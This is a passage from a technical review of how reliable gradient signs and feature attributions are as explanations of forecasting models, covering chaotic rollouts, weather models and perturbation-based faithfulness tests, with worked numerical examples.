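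Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into the program. Changing that number doesn't affect the other entries, whatever the causal relations in the world. They also show that the conditional version can credit an input that the model ignores. For example, if a model outputs x₁, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and x₂ always equals x₁, then x₂ gets a conditional score of 0.25 when both are 1.

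The interventional version, however, runs the model on combinations that may be impossible. It can also hide indirect reliance on a feature. For example, a lender might remove a sensitive feature from its model while the model still tracks it through correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that conditional scores can reveal this reliance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious drawbacks in both versions, since the conditional one requires an additional model of how the features are related.

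Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they explained a linear model of loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. Choosing features by their interventional scores reduced the predicted risk much more. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount by which the log odds of default fall when that feature moves to its average.

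The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of those 40 genes. The model could use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, so scores that described the model accurately were worse at identifying the genes that affected the response.

The practical difference varies a lot between datasets. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared the two kinds of sampling for its own explanation method. The resulting feature rankings had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. The paper recommends reporting results from both kinds of sampling when features are strongly correlated. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies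 by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features.

Users may also find explanations easier to follow when they describe the model rather than the data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version of SHAP that treats every missing feature as independent, even though this version creates the most unrealistic inputs.

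A gradient sign is usually meant to explain what the model computes, so it should depend only on the model. A conditional score also depends on the data, and can change with them even if the model stays the same. But the gradient's critics are right that many readers want to know about realistic windows. Those readers need a different quantity, such as the associated effect, and the analyst should make clear that it is different from the gradient.

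### Explaining trends, seasons and frequencies

Another option is to explain changes that occur in real series. In the lake model, raising both days' levels by 1 raises the forecast by 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Lowering only yesterday's level by 1, which makes the latest rise steeper, raises the forecast by 0.6. "A higher level and a faster rise both raise the forecast" is as faithful as "plus for today, minus for yesterday", and much easier to use. An analyst can compute the derivative for any such pattern from the ordinary gradient, without another backward pass.

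Explaining whole patterns also helps when neighbouring values are partly interchangeable. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) found in *TempShap* that changing one input at a time gives such inputs too little credit. Suppose two inputs both equal 1, the forecast is their average, and the true outcome is 1. Setting either input to zero gives a squared error of 0.25, but setting both to zero gives an error of 1, twice the sum of the separate effects. They use Shapley values to assign 0.5 to each input. In their method, a positive score means that an input reduces the error, not that it raises the forecast.

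Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to components such as trends and frequencies. They split the input window into components, add these back together to get an ordinary window for the model, and differentiate the forecast with respect to the components. The forecasting model doesn't change.

Kechris and colleagues tested this on TimesFM with an artificial series that combined an exponential trend with a seasonal cycle. Ordinary Integrated Gradients highlighted mostly the last few time points. For a forecast one step ahead, the new method attributed +7.5 to the trend and −1.96 to the cycle, close to the true values. Further ahead, the forecast's error grew from 0.2 to 2.14. The trend's contribution was off by 21 per cent and the cycle's by 5.1 per cent, so they concluded that the model was underestimating the trend.

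Here the attribution has the same sign as the forecast's average slope with respect to the strength of the seasonal component. That strength goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the actual window, so the multiplier is always 1 and the attribution of −1.96 equals the average slope along the path. If the slope is roughly constant, a 10 per cent stronger seasonal swing would lower that forecast by about 0.2.

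They also explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Removing the 3 per cent of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while removing the top 3 per cent of time points changed it by 10. This supports the view that the network responds to frequencies, but the comparison is uneven because removing one frequency alters every time point in the window.

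Some forecasting models are built from such components. Google's *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) produces each forecast as a sum of a trend, holiday effects, seasonal cycles and the effects of any external variables, so it can display each term. These terms are exact parts of the forecast, but they don't show how it would change if a past value were different.

*FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural forecaster that learns which frequencies to use and adds up a separate contribution from each. On hourly traffic data, all five training runs found cycles of about 24 and 12 hours, although these periods weren't specified in advance. The contributions add up exactly to the frequency part of the forecast, but the model combines this part with the output of a second network, which receives the whole window and could also use the daily cycle. The contributions therefore aren't guaranteed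 to account for the model's full response to a stronger daily cycle.

The choice of components also determines what an explanation can reveal. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) leaves the seasonal component out of its attributions to focus on what is unusual about the current window. This suits a reader who already knows that demand peaks every evening, but it would hide a model's mistaken response to that peak. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen set of components can produce clean-looking but misleading results. For example, if an analyst splits a series with a weekly cycle into a trend and a daily cycle, some of the weekly pattern may end up in the trend. A sign that seems to describe long-term growth may then partly reflect the difference between weekdays and weekends.

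## Does the sign hold at longer forecast horizons?

Many models predict only one step ahead. To forecast further, they use a rollout, in which each prediction becomes an input for the next. An input's effect on a distant forecast then passes through every prediction in between, and its sign can change along the way.

This happens even in the lake model, which predicts 1.5yₜ − 0.6yₜ₋₁ for tomorrow. If today's level is 1 cm higher and yesterday's is unchanged, the forecast rises by 1.5 cm for tomorrow and 1.65 cm for the next day, as in the storm example. Applying the rule day by day gives a change of +0.03 cm on day 11 and −0.03 cm on day 12. The explanation "a higher level today raises the forecast" holds through day 11 but not on day 12. Because the model is linear, these signs are the same for changes of any size.

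### A product of one-step derivatives

In a model with a single value, the chain rule gives the derivative of the n-th forecast with respect to the starting value x₀ as

f′(x₀) × f′(x₁) × … × f′(xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the model's slope at a value that the rollout passes through. A negative factor reverses the sign of the product. A factor larger than 1 in absolute value increases the product's magnitude, and a smaller one reduces it. For example, if every factor is −0.5, the derivatives at successive horizons are −0.5, +0.25, −0.125 and so on. With several variables, each factor is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian.

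The map f(x) = 4x(1 − x), whose slope is 4 − 8x, is a standard example of chaos. Starting from 0.3, the rollout gives 0.84, then 0.538, then 0.994. The slopes at 0.3, 0.84 and 0.538 are 1.6, −2.72 and −0.30, so the three-step derivative, which is their product, is +1.31. The table also gives the forecasts from slightly lower and higher starting values.

| Step | From 0.25 | From 0.30 | From 0.35 | Derivative at 0.30 |
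|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.840 | 0.910 | +1.60 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.538 | 0.328 | −4.35 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.994 | 0.881 | +1.31 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.022 | 0.419 | −5.18 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.088 | 0.974 | −19.8 |

At step 3, raising the starting value from 0.30 to 0.35 lowers the forecast to 0.881. The derivative implies a rise of about 0.07, to 1.06, which is impossible because the map never exceeds 1. The positive sign is right only for increases of up to about 0.017 in the starting value, compared with up to 0.4 for the signs at steps 1 and 2.

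The derivative's size roughly doubles with each step on average and reaches 455 by step 10. As the starting value increases from 0 to 1, the ten-step forecast rises 512 times and falls 512 times, the same as the ten-layer ReLU network described earlier. A long rollout is in effect a very deep network that repeats the same layers.

### How long do weather models stay linear?

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow exponentially on average until they are as large as the differences between unrelated states. The atmosphere is chaotic, so meteorologists have long studied how far ahead a linear approximation of a weather model remains accurate.

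Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001), in *Linear Regime Duration*, followed pairs of "twin" forecasts in 87 cases from a European forecasting system and 25 from an American one. The linear approximation often failed within a day and never lasted two, although forecasters commonly assumed it held for two or three. Hohenegger and Schär (2008), in *Atmospheric predictability at synoptic versus cloud-resolving scales*, found that the approximation held for 54 hours in a global model with a resolution of about 80 km, but for only 1.5 hours in a model with a 2.2 km grid. The two estimates for global models probably differ because the limit depends on how large the initial differences are and how much error counts as failure. Moist convection, the rising of damp air that produces storms, is particularly hard to approximate linearly, according to *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations*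 (2026).

These studies measured the accuracy of the whole linear approximation. The sign of a predicted change can still be correct after its size has become inaccurate, so they don't directly show when signs fail. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study used a physics-based atmospheric model that allows backpropagation to look for a pattern of ocean cooling that would return an artificially warmed climate to normal. The gradient described how cooling or warming each of five ocean bands would change a loss, which was mainly the mismatch in land temperatures.

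They compared each derivative with the effect of raising and lowering that band by 1 degree. Over runs of 7 and 14 days, the two agreed well, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.87. Over 28 days, the correlation fell to 0.49, and for three of the five bands the signs disagreed in some cases.

The sign also depended on the weather at the start. Dubey and colleagues computed the gradient from twelve starting states, spaced a week apart. At 7 and 14 days, all five derivatives were positive for every starting state. At 28 days, at least one derivative was negative for eight of the twelve.

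### Gradients through learned weather models

Neural weather models are chaotic too. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) added weak noise to the starting state of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts in six-hour steps. The difference between the disturbed and undisturbed forecasts shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from day 3. At that rate, a difference grows 128-fold between day 3 and day 10.

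However, neural models seem to lack the very fast growth of the smallest disturbances. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), tiny disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics-based models, but not in any of the neural ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent AI weather models. A neural model's gradient may therefore stay readable at longer horizons than a physics-based model's. That would make the neural model easier to explain, but the signs could still be wrong about the atmosphere.

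Gradients through long forecasts can still be useful. Vonich and Hakim backpropagated through GraphCast forecasts of up to 32 days, or 128 steps, to find changes to the starting weather that would reduce the forecast error. Across 732 forecasts, these changes cut the ten-day error by an average of 86 per cent. But they made many small changes and recomputed the gradient after each one. They also began with two-day forecasts and lengthened them gradually, because the search becomes difficult beyond about five days. Forecasts longer than 14 days needed higher numerical precision. This kind of search needs the sign to be right only for a very small step, while someone reading an explanation usually has a larger change in mind.

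The improved starting states were also partly specific to GraphCast. At four days, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent, but reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, another neural model, by only 21 per cent.

### When early inputs stop mattering

The product of derivatives can also shrink towards zero. In the lake model, a rise of 1 cm today changes the forecast for day 30 by only about 0.002 cm. This also happens in recurrent networks, which read a window one step at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. The influence of a reading from 100 steps ago passes through about 100 updates. If each update multiplies it by 0.9, only 0.003 per cent remains.

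This is called the vanishing gradient problem because it makes long-range patterns hard to learn. But a tiny gradient may still be a faithful explanation, since the network may have almost stopped responding to its early inputs. Reporting a plus or minus for such an input would be true but misleading. An analyst should first try a larger change to the input, because a saturated network can also have a tiny gradient at an input that matters.

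GraphCast can lose sensitivity to small-scale changes in the starting weather in a single step. Vonich and Hakim (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that the model may quickly damp these changes, so they barely affect the forecast error. A rollout can therefore be nearly insensitive to a change at one grid point but very sensitive to a broad pattern across many points.

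Errors in the one-step derivatives also multiply along the rollout, as *Invertible continuous latent dynamic for long-term data assimilation in complex physical systems* (2026) points out. If a model with one variable overstates every one-step derivative by 5 per cent, its 30-step derivative is 4.3 times its correct value. With several variables, the effects along different paths can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so these errors can reverse the sign of the total.

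A large derivative isn't necessarily more trustworthy than a small one. In *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied gradients with respect to a model's weights, which pass through the same products during training. In a system where they knew how much of the gradient was noise, the gradients from distant steps grew while the share of useful signal in them fell.

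### Models that predict every horizon at once

A network that outputs all horizons together doesn't multiply derivatives over forecast steps. The El Niño network studied by Chen and colleagues turns twelve months of data into 24 monthly forecasts in one pass, so a gradient for month 20 goes through no more forecast steps than one for month 1. This may be one reason its gradients matched its response to realistic changes so well, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a rollout version of the same network. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) compared the two approaches for weather forecasts and found that error built up more slowly when a model predicted the distant horizon directly, but that result is about the accuracy of the forecasts rather than their gradients.

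Direct prediction doesn't make a chaotic system predictable. Suppose a network has to predict the tenth value of the map 4x(1 − x) from a measurement of the starting value that can be off by up to 0.05. Starting values within that range lead to tenth values spread between 0 and 1, with an average close to 0.5. A network trained to minimise squared error would therefore learn to forecast about 0.5 whatever the measurement, and its gradient would be close to zero. That gradient would be faithful to the network, even though the true starting value completely determines the outcome.

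### WassersteinGrad

Essafouri and colleagues also tested whether noise in the wind data shifts their rain network's gradient maps more as the rollout gets longer. The network forecasts rain over France one hour at a time, on a grid of 512 by 640 points about 2.5 km apart. For 100 heavy-rain events around Paris in 2023, they measured how far the map's peak, the point with the largest absolute gradient, moved in forecasts one hour and five hours ahead.

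The peak moved by up to about 32 km for forecasts one hour ahead and up to 115 km for forecasts five hours ahead, while the relative prediction error stayed below 1.5 per cent at both horizons. Essafouri and colleagues suggest that each step of the rollout distorts the map independently and that these distortions add up.

The result has other possible explanations. Wind from a wider area can affect the rain in Paris over five hours than over one, so the peak has more room to move. The peak can also jump a long way when two distant points have nearly equal gradients. The noise was independent at each grid point, whereas errors in real wind data tend to be similar at neighbouring points. Still, the result is a good reason not to attach much meaning to the exact position of a feature on a five-hour gradient map.

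Their proposed fix, WassersteinGrad, computes gradient maps for 20 noisy copies of the input and averages the positions of their features. Suppose one map has a peak 100 km from Paris and another has an equal peak 200 km away in the same direction. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient at each point, would show both peaks at half their height. WassersteinGrad treats each map as a pile of sand and finds the shape that all the piles can be moved into with the least total work, where work is the amount of sand times the squared distance it moves. In this example, that shape is a single peak 150 km from Paris.

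The method treats each map like a pile of sand, which can't have a negative height, so it takes absolute values first. It also rescales each map to add up to 1. If the peak at 100 km were positive and the one at 200 km negative, the result would still be the same single peak. A variant restores signs by multiplying the combined map by the plain gradient of the original input. Because the combined map is never negative, the signs are exactly those of the plain gradient and no more reliable.

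One hour ahead, WassersteinGrad scored about 21 times better than SmoothGrad on one measure of how stable the maps were under noise. Its gain in faithfulness was much smaller. In a test that removed the highest-scoring parts of the wind field, it scored 0.762 at five hours, compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad, a difference well within the margin of error. Essafouri and colleagues measured displacement on absolute gradients too, so their study doesn't show how often the sign at a given point changed.

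### Checking the sign at each horizon

An analyst can compute a gradient for each horizon, using one backward pass per horizon, and report the signs separately. For the lake, the explanation would be "a higher level today raises the forecasts for days 1 to 11 and slightly lowers the forecast for day 12".

In a nonlinear model, the analyst should also rerun the whole rollout with the input raised and then lowered by about its uncertainty, such as the typical error of a thermometer. The table contains these runs for the chaotic map, taking the starting value of 0.3 to be uncertain by 0.05. As the gradient indicates, the forecast rises with the starting value at step 1 and falls at step 2. At step 3, raising and lowering the starting value both lower the forecast, and at steps 4 and 5 both raise it. The analyst should report a plus for step 1, a minus for step 2 and no sign after that.

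Testing input disturbances of several sizes shows where the linear approximation breaks down. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) multiplied an early neural weather model's Jacobian by such disturbances and compared the results with the model's actual responses. The two agreed reasonably well for small disturbances.

Very small changes can be misleading in a chaotic model, because any change leads to slightly different weather. Dubey and colleagues varied the temperature of the equatorial ocean band in eight-day runs and measured the slope of the loss between pairs of runs. When the temperatures were 0.1 degrees apart, 5 of 79 slopes had the opposite sign to the average. When they were 1 degree apart, the slopes varied much less and were about 12 per cent larger than the gradient.

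The other inputs are also uncertain, so the analyst should repeat the test from several plausible starting windows. If the forecast rises in some windows and falls in others, the analyst can report the share in which it rose, or average the forecasts over all the windows and report how that average responds.

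## How do perturbation tests check an explanation, and do they check its sign?

Raising or lowering one input and running the model again checks one statement about that input. To compare explanation methods, researchers need a score for a whole explanation, which may cover hundreds of inputs. They usually remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Most of these tests record only the size of the change, so an explanation with every sign reversed can score as well as the original.

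### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a model forecasts 17, and would forecast 10 if all four of its inputs were at their averages. The inputs contribute 4, 2, 1 and 0 to the difference. A deletion test replaces the inputs with their averages one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and runs the model after each replacement. With a correct ranking, the forecast falls to 13, 11, 10 and 10, a total change of 4, 6, 7 and 7 from the original. With a random ranking, the total change would average 1.75, 3.5, 5.25 and 7. The score is the mean gap between these two sets of changes, which is about 1.6.

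An insertion test starts with all four inputs at their averages and restores the original values, again in order of importance. The forecast rises to 14, 16, 17 and 17, so its distance from the original forecast shrinks to 3, 1, 0 and 0, faster than if the values were restored in a random order.

Deletion and insertion tests can give different results when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose a model outputs the higher of two thermometer readings, both 20 degrees, and deleting a reading replaces it with the average, 10. Deleting one reading doesn't change the output, because the other is still 20. The insertion test starts with both readings at 10, so inserting the first 20 raises the output from 10 to 20, and inserting the second has no further effect.

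Tests of classifiers track the predicted probability of a class instead of a forecast. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, plot this probability as points are removed, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. Their degradation score is the average of the second curve minus the average of the first. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that removing the least relevant points first lowered the probability more, on average, than removing the most relevant first.

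A plain gradient can score poorly on a deletion test even if every derivative is exact. Suppose the forecast is 5a + b, where a is 0.1 above its average and b is 2 above. The gradient is larger for a, but setting a to its average changes the forecast by only 0.5, while doing the same to b changes it by 2. Deletion tests measure how much each input contributes to the forecast, which is what an attribution estimates. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the gradient's signs are wrong.

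### What replaces a deleted value?

A network needs a number in every position of its window, so "deleting" a value means replacing it with another. The choice of replacement can change the direction of the effect as well as its size.

The lake model forecasts tomorrow's level as 1.5 times today's minus 0.6 times yesterday's, with levels measured from the long-run average. If the lake is 2 cm above average today and was 1.5 cm above it yesterday, the forecast is 2.1 cm. Replacing yesterday's level with the average, 0, raises the forecast to 3.0 cm. Replacing it with the level expected given today's, 1.875 cm, lowers the forecast to about 1.9 cm. The model's response to yesterday's level is −0.6 per centimetre in both cases. The forecast moves in opposite directions because the average is below yesterday's actual level and the expected level is above it.

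Baer and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on four datasets and explained the predictions with five methods. They then replaced up to half of each series, in steps of 2 per cent, using several replacements, including zero, the average of the preceding stretch of the series, random noise with the same mean and spread as the series, and the original value with its sign flipped. The table gives the degradation scores for one of the networks on Wafer, a set of sensor recordings from chip manufacturing.

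| Method | Zero | Local average | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.079 | 0.054 | −0.098 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.119 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.177 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.278 | 0.058 | −0.204 |

Feature occlusion scores each point by how much the output changes when something else replaces it. It ranks first when the test replaces points with zeros and last when the test replaces them with noise. Integrated Gradients goes from second place to a negative score. All three columns use the same network and explanations, so the differences come entirely from the test.

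The results also depended on the class. On FordA, a machine-fault dataset with two classes, feature occlusion scored 0.205 on average with zeros as replacements. Baer and colleagues then subtracted a penalty of half the difference between the two classes' scores, which gave −0.001. If the classes have equally many examples, this adjusted score equals the lower of the two classes' scores, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero.

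Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate particular replacement values with particular classes. If a network classifies a flat stretch of zeros as class 0, replacing points in a class 0 recording with zeros won't weaken the prediction, even if the explanation correctly identified the important points.

Forecasting models could have the same problem. Kechyn filled in missing days with zero sales before training the grocery model, so the network could have learned what usually follows a run of zeros. A zero in the input window therefore still carries information about the shop.

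Retraining avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the highest-ranked points of every series, sets the rest to zero in both the training and test data, and trains new networks on the result. If accuracy stays high, the remaining points must contain most of the useful information. But the new networks differ from the one being explained, so the test measures which points are informative in the data. A faithful explanation of a network that relies on uninformative points would do badly.

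### Contributions that cancel

Removing several inputs together can also mislead a test, because their contributions can cancel. Suppose four inputs contribute +3, −3, +1 and +1 to a forecast. Ranking them correctly by size puts the first two on top, but removing those two leaves the forecast unchanged, while removing the other two changes it by 2. A test that compares only the forecasts before and after removal would therefore give the wrong ranking a higher score.

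Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose to remove the inputs one at a time and add up the absolute changes. If xₖ is the series after removing the k points with the largest absolute scores, their cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = |F(x₀) − F(x₁)| + |F(x₁) − F(x₂)| + … + |F(xₖ₋₁) − F(xₖ)|

In the example, the correct ranking gets 3 + 3 = 6 for its top two inputs, while the wrong one gets 1 + 1 = 2. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), applies the same sum to the points with the smallest absolute scores, so lower is better. The correct ranking gets a CPP of 2 and the wrong one gets 6. Jang and colleagues work with classifiers, so their F outputs a list of class probabilities, and they sum the changes across all classes.

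One study compared two ways of using Integrated Gradients on a recurrent network that predicts whether a patient will die, using MIMIC-III hospital records. The signed version removes the points with the most positive scores first, while the unsigned version removes those with the largest absolute scores first.

| Integrated Gradients | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% of points (lower is better) | CPD for the top 50 points (higher is better) |
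|---|---|---|
| Signed | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Unsigned | 97.4% | 0.342 |

The signed version scores better on the first test because nearly all the points it removes supported the prediction, so their effects add up. The unsigned version removes both points that supported the prediction and points that opposed it, so their effects partly cancel. It scores better on CPD because adding up absolute changes prevents this cancellation. Jang and colleagues argue that the older kind of test has led researchers to favour methods that merely align the signs of their scores.

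Neither column was designed to test signs, but the first contains some evidence about them. If the signs had been random, choosing the points with the most positive scores would have mixed supporting and opposing points, and far fewer predictions would have changed. So the signs of Integrated Gradients seem to carry information about whether a point supports the prediction, relative to a value of zero.

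CPD and CPP do not check the sign. Both rank points by the absolute score and add up absolute changes, so reversing every sign in an explanation changes neither the ranking nor the result. In the example, an explanation that gave the contributions as −3, +3, −1 and −1 would still get a perfect 6.

The cumulative measures also depend on the replacement values. Jang and colleagues also developed a variant of Integrated Gradients that keeps random stretches of the series at their original values while scaling the rest down to zero. On the hospital data, it beat GradientSHAP by 0.597 to 0.522 when the replacement values were zeros, but both scored 0.250 when they were averages.

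### Tests on forecasters

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Kechyn's study is one of the few to apply deletion and insertion to a forecasting model. It took 30 series at random from the 174,685 in the grocery data, ranked the inputs of each, and compared the resulting curves with those from a random order. The mean gap was 0.217 for deletion (p < 0.001) and 0.271 for insertion (p < 0.01). Gaps this large would be very unlikely if the rankings were no better than random. Results were similar with five different background samples for SHAP.

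The gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a random order would beat the explanation for about 18 per cent of series in deletion and 27 per cent in insertion. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across the population of series, but not that it explains every series equally well.

It's also not entirely clear which explanation passed the test. Kechyn's main proposal divides a forecast among a few groups of inputs, such as recent trend and promotions, by revealing one group at a time. But the test ranks individual positions, and its results depend on SHAP's background sample, so it seems to support the SHAP scores for single positions rather than the group contributions. In either case, the test measures how much the forecast changes, so an explanation that gave the promotion effect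 the right size but the wrong sign would produce the same gaps.

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, tested explanations of MOMENT, a general-purpose forecaster, on four datasets. They replaced the highest-ranked past values with the dataset's average and recorded the absolute change in the forecast at each of 72 horizons. A horizon passed if the change was large enough relative to the forecast and clearly exceeded the change from replacing random or low-ranked values.

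| Method | Electricity transformers | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 13.9% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 7.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 48.5% |
| Semantic flow | 99.1% | 88.9% | 67.1% | 96.3% |

Semantic flow, Li and colleagues' own method, scores past values by how much the network's internal representation changes as the window moves forward in time. These scores are never negative, so they contain no information about direction, yet the method beat Integrated Gradients on three of the four datasets. Since an explanation without signs can win this test, winning it isn't evidence that another explanation's signs are right.

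Zhao and colleagues found that whether using a sign helps can depend on what replaces the deleted inputs. Their TempShap scores are positive for inputs that reduce the forecast error and negative for inputs that increase it. They tested the scores in 27 runs, training each of three kinds of forecaster three times on each of three datasets. In each run, they deleted inputs in order of their scores and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse.

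When Zhao and colleagues replaced deleted inputs with averages, the signed ranking beat PAX-TS, a method based on small local changes to the input, in 24 of 27 runs, and the unsigned ranking beat it in 14. They explain that deleting inputs in signed order removes the helpful ones first, leaving harmful ones that make the forecast worse. They then replaced each deleted value with its expected value given the remaining inputs. The signed ranking now beat PAX-TS in only 3 of 27 runs, while the unsigned ranking beat it in 17. They describe the reason for this reversal as an open problem.

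Since the scores concern accuracy rather than the direction of the forecast, neither test can confirm the sign of a gradient.

### Masking the negative scores

Pandey and colleagues test the sign of an explanation. Their network gives each time point a positive and a negative score for the predicted class. They set the 2 or 5 per cent of points with the most negative scores to zero and measure the change in the logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability. If those points counted against the prediction, the logit should rise.

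On brain recordings used to identify stages of sleep, the logit rose by 0.26 with Pandey and colleagues' own method and by 0.16 to 0.17 with Integrated Gradients, while random masking lowered it by 0.11 to 0.15. On animal sounds, the logit fell for every method, and on the FordA recordings it hardly changed. The researchers conclude that most of those recordings contain no points that count against the prediction.

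Another explanation for the result on animal sounds is that masking itself lowers the logit. Masking a random 2 per cent of points lowered it by 0.25, while masking the points that Pandey and colleagues' method scored as negative lowered it by only 0.07. Compared with random masking, those points may have had an effect in the expected direction, but the results varied so much between samples that the difference could be noise. The test also averages over four networks, although most of the explanations came from only one, so a sign that is correct for that network can count as a failure on another.

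This test can be adapted to forecasts, but it checks the sign of an attribution, not of a gradient. In the electricity example, the temperature was two degrees below average and the forecast's derivative with respect to temperature was −0.3. Replacing the temperature with the average lowers the forecast by 0.6, which agrees with the positive attribution of today's cold. It also agrees with the negative gradient, but only because the replacement was warmer than the original. To test a gradient this way, an analyst has to multiply the derivative by the replacement minus the original and compare the product's sign with the sign of the change in the forecast.

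### A direct sign test

It's simpler to choose the changes so that their direction is known. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem already gives a reason to query the model about the behaviour of interest, and for a gradient-sign explanation the procedure is short:

1. Choose one forecast value, such as the median for tomorrow, and compute its gradient.
2. Raise one input by several amounts, from a tiny step to the largest change a user is likely to care about, and run the model each time. Then lower it by the same amounts.
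3. Set aside any run in which the forecast moved by less than a threshold fixed in advance, such as a tenth of the typical forecast error. For the tiny steps, the threshold only has to exclude rounding errors.
4. Count how often the remaining changes went in the direction that the gradient implies, separately for each step size and for raising and lowering.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and windows, and compare the result with always guessing the more common direction.

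The demand curve 50 + 0.02(T − 18)² shows why the counts should be separate. At 16 degrees, the forecast is 50.08 gigawatts and the gradient is −0.08, so warming should lower the forecast and cooling should raise it.

| Step | Change after warming | Change after cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| 2 degrees | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| 4 degrees | 0.00 | +0.64 |
| 5 degrees | +0.10 | +0.90 |

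Leaving out the zero, the gradient has the right sign in six of seven runs (86 per cent). The sign is reliable for cooling and for small amounts of warming but wrong for a warming of 5 degrees, which the overall percentage doesn't show.

The comparison with a constant guess matters because the effects in a forecasting model often have mostly the same sign. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tested changes raise the forecast and 100 lower it. If the gradient correctly predicts 880 of the rises and 40 of the falls, its accuracy is 92 per cent, only slightly better than the 90 per cent from always guessing "up". It correctly predicts only 40 per cent of the falls, which may be the cases a user most needs to know about.

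The analyst should also report how many runs fell below the threshold. If most did, the explanation consists largely of signs for inputs that barely matter, and a high success rate on the rest could be misleading.

For Kechyn's window, testing three step sizes in both directions takes six runs for each of the 90 sales values. Each of the 90 promotion flags needs only one run, because it can only switch to its other value. That makes 630 forecasts in addition to the original one, and each run shows the effect on all 16 forecast days. The gradient method needs one backward pass per forecast day, or 16 in total, and each pass usually takes only a few times as much computation as a forecast.

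An analyst can estimate how reliable the signs are in general by testing a random sample of inputs. Suppose the analyst picks 200 inputs, each from a different window, and tests one step size in one direction. This takes 400 forecasts, including the originals. If the gradient's sign is right 90 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. This is enough to decide whether to trust the signs for steps of that size, but not to find out which individual signs are wrong.

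Some inputs can't move in both directions. If a shop sold nothing on a certain day, its sales that day can't realistically be lower, so only the upward steps count. Changing a single day may also produce an unusual window, so the team can apply the same test to a whole pattern, such as higher sales throughout the week.

### Finite-difference checks

If a gradient has the wrong sign even for tiny steps, the software may have returned the wrong derivative. Climate and weather modellers have a standard way to detect this. They compare the gradient with a finite difference, which is the change in the output divided by the size of a small step. The central version uses one step in each direction:

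[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

*From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026), a tutorial on computing the derivatives of simulators, recommends changing all the inputs together in a random direction, so that two runs check the whole gradient. The expected result is the sum of each derivative times the corresponding entry of the direction. The tutorial then repeats the comparison with several step sizes.

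For a correct gradient, the error plotted against the step size is V-shaped. The error is large for large steps because the function curves, and it shrinks as the steps get smaller until rounding errors make it rise again. With a wrong gradient, the error levels off and never becomes small. In the example where the software treated the window's mean as a constant, the returned derivative was −0.01 and the true one was +0.006. The finite difference would be +0.006 for any reasonable step, so it would never match the returned derivative.

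Rounding matters more for neural networks than for most simulators, because many networks store numbers with only about seven significant digits. Near 50, the numbers they can store are about 0.000004 apart. At 16 degrees, a step of 0.0001 degrees should change the demand forecast by 0.000008, only twice that gap, so the estimated slope could be badly wrong. A step of 0.1 degrees would work much better.

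The tutorial also advises against running the check where the gradient is small, because the relative error is hard to interpret there. But that is also where the gradient's sign is most likely to be wrong for larger steps.

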